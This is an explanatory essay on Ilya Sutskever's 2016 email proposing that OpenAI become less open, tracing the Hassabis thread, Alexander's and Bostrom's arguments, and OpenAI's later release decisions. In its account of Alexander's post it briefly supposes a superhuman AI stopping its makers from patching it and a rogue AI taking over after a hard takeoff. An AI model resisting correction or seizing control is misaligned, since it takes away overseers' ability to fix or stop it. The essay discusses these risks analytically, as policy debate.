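# Ilya Sutskever's January 2016 email on OpenAI becoming "less open"

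## The email exchange of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence lab OpenAI, sent a two-paragraph email to fellow founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open about its research as it got closer to building AI, and that the lab's name did not commit it to staying open. Musk replied, "Yup". The exchange stayed private until March 2024, when OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. At the trial two years later, OpenAI's lawyer cross-examined Musk about his reply, according to live coverage by Robertson (2026).

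Open-sourcing software means publishing its code so that anyone can use and change it; with AI, this often includes the trained model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though Field warns in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that people often define the term vaguely. A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to far superhuman AI so fast that there is little time to test the system or respond to it. Sutskever wrote of getting closer to building "AI", but he must have meant something like AGI, since researchers were already building ordinary AI.

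### OpenAI and DeepMind at the end of 2015

OpenAI's founders had announced the lab three weeks before the exchange, on 11 December 2015. According to Field, they had filed its articles of incorporation on 8 December. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. The version on its website also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The press release that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* has "as is possible safely" instead, so at least one version included a qualification about safety from the start.

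Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, who came from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Fortune (2015) listed Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer and Sutskever, formerly a research scientist at Google, as research director. At its launch, the lab announced $1 billion in donations, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in its first few years. OpenAI (2024) later said the non-profit had actually received, in total, less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

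Musk said in a 2023 podcast that he had worked hard to recruit Sutskever away from Google, an account that Fortune (2023) retold when OpenAI's leadership split that November. Sutskever's decision was still uncertain on the day of the announcement, when Musk emailed Altman to ask whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word.

Google mattered because the founders saw OpenAI partly as a check on it. Musk put this most bluntly in a 2023 tweet that Fortune (2023) quoted, saying that OpenAI was meant to be an open-source non-profit and a "counterweight to Google". He wrote that long after falling out with the company, but the emails of 2015 support him. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that, if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In November Musk proposed calling the new lab "Freemind"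 because he wanted its work to be freely available to all. Field quotes him contrasting this with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010 and Google had since bought, was Google's leading AI lab. Its relations with OpenAI were bad from the first day. On 11 December, hours before the launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and that its people had been cornering researchers at the field's main conference. This was hearsay, but Altman proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year in response. By late February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", in an email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

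Hassabis's new year's greeting to Musk falls between those two emails.

### The four messages

Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), a newsletter that reprints correspondence from public records, has the whole thread as it stood in the 2026 trial document. The times printed on the messages are confusing, because they come from mail programs set to different time zones. At face value, Musk forwarded Hassabis's email almost two hours before he received it and then needed six hours to answer Sutskever. Converted to a single zone, the sequence is ordinary:

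| Message | Time as printed | Central time | UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis to Musk | 10:12:32 AM CST | 10:12 | 16:12 |
| Musk forwards it to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman | 8:18 AM | 10:18 | 16:18 |
| Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman | 11:06 AM (trial document); 9:06 AM (2024 release) | 11:06 | 17:06 |
| Musk to Sutskever, copied to Altman and Brockman | 17:11:18 UTC | 11:11 | 17:11 |

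The forward doesn't give a time zone, but 8:18 only makes sense as Pacific time, two hours behind Central. The two times printed on Sutskever's email are also two hours apart. The exchange took just under 59 minutes, from Hassabis's message to Musk's "Yup". Sutskever replied about 48 minutes after receiving the forwarded message, and Musk agreed five minutes later.

Hassabis began by wishing Musk well for the new year and congratulating him on the landing of a Falcon 9, the SpaceX rocket that gave the thread its subject line. He had seen Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI give many interviews praising the open-sourcing of AI, and he presumed Musk realised that this was "not some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked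 to a blog post, which he was sure Musk had already seen, for the more obvious arguments, and mentioned "other important considerations" without naming any. He closed by asking for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded this to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes later without adding a comment. He may have wanted help with a reply, or may just have thought they should see it.

Sutskever's answer has two paragraphs. In the first, he wrote that the article concerns a hard takeoff scenario, and he set out the reasoning. If a hard takeoff occurs, and a safe AI takes more work to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing all of OpenAI's work would help "someone unscrupulous" who had enormous computing power to create an unsafe one, and that system would go through the hard takeoff. It is a little unclear whose argument this is. Grammatically it is a summary of the article, but Sutskever's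 "we" already applies it to OpenAI, and he raised no objection to any step.

In the second paragraph, Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI gets closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name means that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it exists, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that, "for recruitment purposes", sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term".

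Many readers have never seen that parenthesis. In the main text of its 2024 post, OpenAI ended the quotation at "science" with three dots, although the emails it released with the post included the rest. Fortune (2024) stopped at the same word, without the dots. Willison (2024), a programmer whose blog circulated the passage widely, kept the parenthesis but cut the beginning, so that the quotation opens with "If a hard takeoff occurs". Without the opening words about the article, Sutskever seems to raise the takeoff scenario unprompted, when he was responding to a text that a rival had sent to Musk.

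The fourth message is Musk's one-word reply, "Yup." He did not say whether he agreed with the takeoff argument, the plan to become less open, the interpretation of the name, the point about recruitment, or all of them.

### Which article he meant

Sutskever wrote only "the article", with no title, author or link. He almost certainly meant "Should AI Be Open?", a blog post that Hassabis had linked. The link was in the message Sutskever was answering, it is the only one in the thread, and the post's subject fits his description. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the post on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. It argues that open AI could be dangerous if progress comes suddenly.

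Nor did anyone have to wait for the trial to work this out. The GitHub user sdan (2024) copied OpenAI's released emails onto that code-sharing site on 6 March 2024, the day after they came out, and the full address of Alexander's post is there in the copy. (sdan's copy also tidies the spelling, so "opensorucing" has become "open-sourcing".)

### The sender's name

Readers in 2024 could not see who had sent the link because OpenAI had masked the sender's name at the top and bottom of the message. It had also masked the names of Musk's family in the greeting and Hassabis's name elsewhere in the release. In sdan's copy of a December 2018 email, Musk laments that humanity's future is in the hands of someone whose name is blanked out. The version that Internal Tech Emails lists gives the name as "Demis".

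The trial revealed the name that had been masked in the earlier release. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by three o'clock each afternoon. The two-page thread entered evidence as defence exhibit 516 on 30 April 2026, the fourth day of the trial, and shows Hassabis's name in full on the message. The wording of Sutskever's two paragraphs is the same in the release and the exhibit, apart from the spelling that sdan had corrected, so the unmasking changed only what people know about the email's setting.

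The unnamed correspondent was Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI's founders most wanted to keep in check. A reader in 2024 could have taken him for a concerned friend or an academic. If Altman's information was right, DeepMind had tried to hire away OpenAI's whole staff three weeks earlier. It is not obvious whether DeepMind would have gained from a less open OpenAI, so Hassabis's position is not a clear reason to discount his warning. Openness helped OpenAI to recruit, as Sutskever acknowledges in parentheses, and DeepMind was competing for the same people. But a rival that publishes everything also gives its discoveries away. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told Musk in January 2018, after moving to Tesla, that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by doing its research in the open. On that view, Hassabis was arguing against an arrangement from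 which DeepMind stood to gain.

Hassabis had asked Musk for counter-arguments, but neither the emails OpenAI released in 2024 nor the trial exhibit includes a reply to Hassabis. Musk sent his "Yup" to Sutskever and copied Altman and Brockman. He may have answered Hassabis by phone or in a message that has not been made public. Sutskever's email would not have served as a rebuttal, because it did not dispute Hassabis's main point that open-sourcing everything could become dangerous.

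## The argument for becoming less open

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the Slate Star Codex post that Hassabis had linked, Scott Alexander argued over several thousand words that AI probably shouldn't be open source at all. Sutskever condensed the argument into one long sentence and drew a milder conclusion from it, that OpenAI could publish everything for the time being and hold back later.

### Alexander's case

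Alexander begins with a story about a home-made nuclear bomb. In 1920 some far-sighted elites worry that the first country with atomic weapons will rule the world, so they start their own Manhattan Project. They learn that a bomb needs uranium, which one country could monopolise. They keep working until they have a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but a builder who gets it slightly wrong will blow up the whole hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

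The elites stand for OpenAI's founders. Alexander quotes the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman about the new lab, in which Altman said that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought this missed the danger. He doubted that anybody could control the first superhuman AI, and thought that even a villain controlling it would be better than nobody controlling it.

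He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had always been that the smartest researchers would see what was at stake and give Dr. Good an advantage by joining that team. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

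Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach makes sense if AI improves slowly, since there would be many roughly equal AIs and time to adjust them. He worried about a hard takeoff because something like it had happened before. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but hominids then took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that the hard part of intelligence might be a few basic principles, enough to make an AI as smart as a cow, and that going further might only require simulating more neurons.

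A fast jump is much worse if it is hard to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend, which is called the control problem. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which has a simple task and tens of millions of daily testers but still occasionally directs someone to drive off a cliff. Google can patch Google Maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might stop them from patching it. Tests on a cow-level system may also reveal little about how a superhuman one will behave.

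He then asked what benefits openness would bring in return. In response to the worry that one company will dominate, he pointed out that Apple and Google outcompeted Microsoft, which once seemed unbeatable, and that governments break up or regulate companies that become too powerful. He could not consider the rich having better AIs comparable to extinction. Even Google secretly taking over the world seemed to him a smaller disaster than a rogue AI. He concluded that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

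This is the weakest part of the post. Governments can only restrain an AI company if they have time to react, and Alexander's main fear is a world in which nobody has that time. He saw this problem and answered that OpenAI's plan fails in that world too, because if AIs become that powerful that quickly and still obey their users, giving the research to Dr. Evil is a bad idea. That is a fair objection to OpenAI's plan, but it doesn't make a secret monopoly any safer.

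### Sutskever's version

The first paragraph of Sutskever's email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces along with the founders' other correspondence, has four premises:

1. A hard takeoff occurs.
2. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI.
3. OpenAI open-sources everything.
4. Someone unscrupulous has access to an overwhelming amount of hardware.

These premises don't fully support Sutskever's conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as AI gets nearer. They describe one kind of world in which publishing everything would be disastrous, but Sutskever didn't say how likely that world is or how valuable openness would be in the others. Alexander at least attempted that comparison. Sutskever may have thought it unnecessary in a short email to people who had founded a lab on the benefits of openness.

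Another difference is that Alexander feared somebody careless, while Sutskever wrote of somebody unscrupulous, who sounds more like Dr. Evil. The motive matters little to the outcome, since in both versions the disaster is an AI that nobody made safe, but it matters more for deciding whom to watch. A lab might hope to keep its work from people with bad intentions, but a well-meaning lab in a hurry, possibly OpenAI itself, can be as careless as Dr. Amoral.

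Sutskever added the hardware condition. Alexander mentioned that Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer but did not use this in his argument. If hardware is a requirement, the danger comes from the most careless of those with enormous computing power, rather than from the most careless person in the world. Because this group is far smaller, its worst member is probably not as bad as the worst person alive.

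Sutskever and Alexander are closer on timing than they first appear. Near the end of his post, Alexander hoped that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Sutskever's plan to publish now and share less later is a rough version of such a process.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows when secrecy would help. Suppose a careful lab has just finished designing a very powerful AI, and whoever builds it first will decide what happens to everyone else. Working from that design, a careless builder with enough hardware would need 6 months to make an unsafe system, while the careful lab would need 18 months to make a safe one.

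| What happens to the design | Careless builder finishes | Careful lab finishes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes it | Month 6 | Month 18 | Careless builder |
| The lab keeps it secret, and rediscovery takes 24 months | Month 30 | Month 18 | Careful lab |
| The lab keeps it secret, and rediscovery takes 6 months | Month 12 | Month 18 | Careless builder |

Secrecy helps only if a careless rival would need more than 12 months to rediscover the secret, because building the system safely takes 12 months longer. The total length of the project makes no difference. If the unsafe system took 48 months and the safe one 60, the secret would still have to last more than 12. If there are several careless rivals, even the quickest must need more than 12 months to rediscover it.

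A shortage of hardware can delay an unsafe system just as secrecy can. If the lab publishes its design but the careless builder needs 15 months to get the machines, the unsafe system arrives in month 21 and the careful lab still finishes first. Sutskever's fourth premise rules out this case because it assumes the unscrupulous builder has the hardware from the start.

### Whether a hard takeoff is likely

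The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered Alexander's post two months after the emails, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions could afford. The winner of the race would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, so neither the hardware nor the efficiency would be likely to grow explosively afterwards. An AI would also need knowledge, which it could gain only by interacting with the world.

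Hibbard also responded to the idea of simply adding neurons. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of 10,000, yet neurons stay about 2.6 connections apart because each neuron in a bigger brain has more connections. If AI works like a brain, enlarging it means adding connections faster than neurons, which makes explosive growth harder.

The brain comparison depends heavily on that "if". The point about efficiency is better, but the first team to reach human-level AI only has to beat its rivals. Its system could still be far from the limit of what its machines can do, and a later discovery might get far more out of the same hardware. Hibbard gives good reasons to think a hard takeoff is less likely than Alexander feared, but doesn't rule one out.

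Alexander's own sign of a hard takeoff was a toy AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and, by 1 February, had proved the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function and prime numbers) and started building a ring around the sun. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but this followed years of gradual progress. Earlier systems had reached medal level on olympiad problems, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt at the hypothesis that improved a related result.

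So AI reached Alexander's mathematical landmark without jumping from cow-level in a month, and without the ring. That counts against his account of how AI would get there, but it doesn't show that later progress will be gradual. The last steps were quick. Williams says a language model first solved a somewhat famous problem exactly six months before the proof. He also leaves open whether the skill will speed up AI research or barely extend beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

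### Safety and hardware

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander recommended to his readers, gives a fuller defence of the second premise, that safe AI is harder to build. Bostrom (2016) first examined the question in a technical report, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and published a revised version in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He thanks Hassabis for comments in both versions.

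Bostrom suggests that a lab may be able to add some controls only once the rest of the AI is finished. If adding them takes six more months and rivals are close behind, the lab may lose its lead to one that skips them. Safety measures might also make the AI itself worse. A safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one is of little use to a lab that is barely ahead.

Openness could make safety easier, though. Bostrom notes that people can fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works, so outside critics may help safety research more than the rest of AI research. But in the invented example, once the lab publishes the whole design, outsiders must eliminate all 12 months of extra safety work just to bring the careful lab level with the careless one. Publishing only the safety techniques is more promising, because it can shorten the careful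 lab's work without giving away the design. Bostrom thinks this kind of openness "seems unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else.

Hibbard asked how anyone can know that Dr. Good is good. Secrecy protects the world only if the person keeping the secret is careful. Hibbard wanted strong public pressure for transparency so that all the Dr. Goods would have to behave well, and he praised DeepMind for making its work open source, two months after DeepMind's chief had warned Musk about doing so. Sutskever's argument assumes that the unscrupulous builder is someone other than OpenAI. Bostrom says in a footnote that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

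Hibbard also thought that secret projects would be exposed by their need for hardware, and that governments could find and stop them if the public insisted. Stopping them would make the fourth premise false even if every lab published everything. But governments would have to act wherever such hardware exists, including against their own projects.

In an email of 19 February 2016, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever wrote that "we lack key ideas", and that massive clusters of computers helped but mattered less. If he was right, publishing research gives away what the field most lacks, which strengthens his case for becoming less open. But OpenAI later wrote that in early 2017 it realised AGI would need vast quantities of computing power. The more hardware AGI needs, the fewer people can misuse a published design, although large companies and governments still can.

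Bostrom found that openness could favour either those who already hold power or a small group. When everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours those who are already rich or in government. But if plenty of hardware is available and only one last idea is missing, open research makes it more likely that a small group will find it and take control.

### What to publish

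Sutskever's third premise is that OpenAI publishes everything, but a lab can withhold some information without becoming secretive. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) made this case in *Clopen AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. She proposed deciding separately whether to release each kind of information. She thought releasing papers and data was less dangerous than releasing code, because researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network from a paper alone. She wrote that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI, particularly before extensive testing, would be "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down.

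She also opposed withholding all the code. A lab could publish the code that specifies the AI's goal and withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system. This assumes that the goal is in separate, readable code, which may not be true of an AI that learns much of its behaviour from data.

Krakovna's compromise is to keep sharing papers and be most careful with code, whereas Sutskever said that OpenAI need not share the science at all. In the example, a published paper would still leave a rival some work to do, though perhaps less than 12 months of it. Her approach is safer than publishing everything, but it may still share too much near the end of a race.

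### When to stop

Bostrom gives the best support for Sutskever's timing. In the short run, openness spreads useful techniques and probably does more good than harm. If advanced AI is far away, whatever a lab publishes now would probably spread before the final stage anyway, so publishing it does little harm. Openness becomes dangerous late in the race, when it gives the leader more close rivals and removes the option of pausing. A lab that starts open and closes at the right time might get the benefits of openness while avoiding its main danger.

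He also saw that a lab that can close whenever it likes has made no credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. This weakens one argument for openness, which is that it makes a monopoly on AI less likely. Bostrom suggests that going from closed to open may be easier than the reverse, so a lab may keep more options by starting closed. Using openness to recruit, as Sutskever proposed, could make closing harder. Bostrom notes that able young researchers have the most to gain from publishing, so the people whom openness attracts may be the most upset when it ends.

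Benjamin Hoffman argued in 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that the damage could begin long before then. DeepMind had held a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work. OpenAI became a credible competitor, which made a race more likely, and its publications helped others become competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

But Hoffman applied this only to research that leads towards superintelligence. He thought OpenAI's work probably didn't, in which case sharing it was better than withholding it, although the lab would still draw money and attention away from long-term safety research. Sutskever could accept most of this and reply that OpenAI's short-term work was far from AGI. Whether early publication was harmless then depends on how far OpenAI was from AGI, which neither of them could judge with much confidence. Hoffman's argument also assumes that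 DeepMind would use its lead well, and OpenAI's founders did not trust it to.

Sutskever names no capability or test for "closer" that OpenAI could use to decide when to start becoming less open. A hard takeoff makes that decision especially difficult because it leaves so little warning. If Alexander was right that a few principles sufficient for a cow-level AI might be most of what a builder needs, the most dangerous results could be published while AI still looks unimpressive.

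A lab also cannot take back what it has published. In the invented example, a careless builder who has read everything the lab published before closing only has to rediscover what the lab finds afterwards. If that takes 6 months, the careless builder wins even if nothing more leaks. The lab must stop publishing early enough that the part it withholds would take more than 12 months to rediscover, and it must recognise when to stop before it has the finished design.

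Other founders also considered withholding technology. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker that in the longer term it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Altman specified who would decide, but neither founder explained in these messages how OpenAI would recognise a dangerous result before publishing it.

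## What "open" meant at OpenAI

In his second paragraph, Sutskever distinguished sharing the benefits of AI from sharing the science. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant only that everyone should gain from the finished AI, whether or not they knew how to make it. By that definition, OpenAI did not have to publish the methods, results and code that would let other people build the same systems. Three weeks earlier, he and Brockman had signed a launch announcement that seemed to commit OpenAI to sharing both.

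### Three test cases

The distinction works well for a free chatbot whose makers keep their methods secret, and for a research paper that leads to no product. A model that anyone can download is harder to classify.

| What the lab offers | Does it share the science? | Does it share the benefits? | Can the lab take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot, secret methods | No | Yes, on the lab's terms | Yes |
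| Published paper, no product | Yes | Only if someone builds on it | No |
| Downloadable model | Partly | Yes, for anyone with the hardware | No |

People can run and alter a downloadable model on their own machines, but it need not come with the training data or the code that produced it, so a rival who has the model may still not know how to make a better one. If "open" means only that everyone benefits from AI, handing out copies of a finished AGI would be about as open as a lab could be. But it would also be the worst choice by Sutskever's own argument, because an unscrupulous person with the hardware would no longer have to build anything. His definition of "open" therefore doesn't say how far to share a finished AI, and only the hard takeoff argument in his first paragraph sets a limit.

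The founders wanted to stop anyone from having too much power over AI, so it matters whether the lab can take back what it provides. A company that runs a free chatbot can start charging for it, block a user or switch it off. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said that it advanced its mission through a free version of its chatbot that hundreds of millions of people used every day, and mentioned farmers in Kenya and India whose advice services had become far cheaper. Those benefits are real, but OpenAI keeps control of the technology. A chatbot on one company's servers also does little to create the many separate AIs that Altman had hoped would restrain bad actors.

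### What the founders said elsewhere

Altman suggested a cautious first plan to Musk in June 2015. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. They would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By December Altman was promising much more in public. In the interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Steven Levy asked him whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". "Available to everyone", another phrase he used, could describe a free service, but he also said that people who repurposed the work would not have to share the result, and repurposing software requires a copy of it. He was promising to give away superhuman AI itself, which is exactly what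 Sutskever argued against.

OpenAI was more careful in its launch announcement, writing that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This did not oblige researchers to publish, but the announcement also contained no hint that the encouragement might end.

OpenAI's legal documents are looser still. It later attached its certificate of incorporation and bylaws to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. The certificate says the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but doesn't say when that would be. The bylaws, which governed the board, took effect on 4 January 2016, two days after Sutskever's email. Their 11 pages deal with elections, committees, audits and grants, and do not include the rule on releasing dangerous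 technology that Altman had described to Musk in November. Altman had also said that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule, so a version of it may exist there.

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption later in 2016, it told the tax authority that regularly sharing its research with the public "is central to the mission of OpenAI", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI also said it would release software under open-source licences but keep ownership of its intellectual property. Months earlier, Sutskever had written that it was fine not to share the science. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI was describing only its early years, but an official reading the application probably wouldn't have understood it that way.

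OpenAI's official wording moved towards Sutskever's definition. The launch announcement had called for AI itself to be spread as widely as possible. In the 2017 registration form, OpenAI wanted this for "AI's benefits" instead, though it also wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". By 2018, "Broadly distributed benefits" was the first heading in its Charter. These changes may have had nothing to do with his email, but OpenAI was now promising what he had said the "Open" in its name meant.

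### The recruitment clause

Sutskever's only stated reason for sharing everything in the meantime was recruitment. Alex Kantrowitz concluded in Big Technology's *After Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* that openness was "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source".

The email's wording supports him well. Sutskever did not say that openness speeds up science, lets outsiders check a lab's work or weakens Google. Other founders' emails also support this reading. When Musk edited the launch announcement, he wrote that its whole point was "to attract top talent". Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire".

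OpenAI needed something to offer researchers besides money. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a little Y Combinator stock, and that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. A researcher who turns down that much money probably wants something else from the job, and freedom to publish is an obvious candidate.

The email also supports another reading, that the founders planned to be open at first and had a safety reason for stopping later. Sutskever's sentence about becoming less open comes right after the hard takeoff argument, and he tied the change to getting closer to building AI, without mentioning profit or having hired enough people.

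OpenAI did not keep the idea of becoming less open entirely private. Brockman's draft answer to *Wired* allowed for withholding dangerous technology later, though it promised to give away the benefits "in all cases". While it was still a non-profit with a staff of 60, OpenAI said on its website that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Anyone who read that page before taking a job at OpenAI knew that its openness might not last. The people who joined at the launch had only the announcement to go on, unless somebody told them privately.

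These readings are compatible, because recruitment can explain why OpenAI was open in 2016 and safety can explain why it would stop. Kantrowitz goes too far in treating recruitment as nearly the whole motive. Sutskever was writing a quick email about the dangers of openness and had little reason to list all its benefits. But "the founders had a plan" is also too generous for a proposal that set no date and that only Musk answered.

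Kantrowitz also noticed that when a company ties secrecy to the approach of AGI, outsiders can't easily tell whether it believes AGI is close or is using the claim as cover for keeping its research proprietary. The reasons OpenAI gave for withholding things help somewhat in distinguishing the two.

### What OpenAI released and withheld

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to share more safety, policy and standards research. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

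The first big test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that had learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which lists Sutskever among its authors, announced that the lab would publish a paper and a much smaller model but withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less and called the decision an experiment. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to give everyone else more time to prepare.

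OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8% of the full size and the next was about a quarter. Selected research institutions studied the full model before OpenAI released it to everyone in November 2019.

This was a safety reason, but a different one from Sutskever's in 2016. OpenAI was worried about what people might do with a fairly weak model, not that GPT-2 was about to go through a hard takeoff. The reason is easy to believe because OpenAI had little business to protect. In a draft announcement the following month, it said it was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products. According to The Decoder, Altman said in his April 2026 statement of principles that the concerns were overblown in hindsight, but that the episode led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems step by step.

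In 2016 openness was supposed to attract researchers to OpenAI. By 2022 competition was part of the discussion, and it could be a reason to release a model as well as to withhold one. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed the board about open source, in a message from the trial that Willison (2026) quotes. He wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3, small enough to run on consumer hardware, before Stability or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

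Around the same time, OpenAI dropped its formal commitment to open source. According to a summary of OpenAI's closing argument in KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial, the company publicly amended its certificate in 2022 to remove the open-source wording, so as not to accelerate competitors' progress. That reason could be commercial or about safety. A company loses money when its rivals catch up, but Alexander's Dr. Good would also want to avoid helping Dr. Amoral. It is hard to tell from the decision alone which motive mattered more.

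OpenAI's 98-page technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, contained plenty of test results but left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how OpenAI had put together the data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told Vincent in an interview for *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to make and that many companies wanted to do the same thing.

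GPT-2 and GPT-4 were closed in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI published a paper explaining the science behind GPT-2 but kept the full model from the public. It offered GPT-4 to the public as a product and kept most of the science secret, which is much closer to what Sutskever had described in 2016. His reason, however, was safety. Guarding GPT-4 from competitors is hard to reconcile with the promise OpenAI made on its website in its non-profit years, that it would "not keep information private for private benefit". OpenAI could answer that it needs revenue to build AGI for everyone, so its commercial success is a public benefit. But that reasoning would justify almost any trade secret, so the promise would rule out very little.

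Secrecy also made GPT-4's safety harder to judge. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that without information about the training data, people couldn't tell where GPT-4 would fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access. This let outsiders test the system, but only those OpenAI chose. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons to withhold the details but that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

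Altman spoke in favor of more openness in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese lab DeepSeek had unsettled the industry with a strong model that anyone could download. A Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and publishing some research. Altman said OpenAI was discussing it and he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. He added that not everyone at the company agreed. In August, OpenAI released two language models with downloadable weights. Competition is the most likely explanation for the timing, since DeepSeek had just shown that an open model could win users and attention.

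Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI open-sources some of its technology, but that it had open-sourced none while Musk was there, according to KTVU. The second claim conflicts with OpenAI's website from the non-profit years, which listed Musk as a sponsor and said that the lab open-sourced software tools for AI research. Brockman may have been thinking only of AI models, but the question was about "any of its technology".

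### Sutskever in 2023

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He did not say that OpenAI was following an old plan. He added that it makes no sense to open-source AGI if it is going to be extremely powerful, and that this would be "completely obvious to everyone" in a few years.

This admission of a mistake is odd, because Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should publish everything for a while and then stop. Stopping was already part of his plan.

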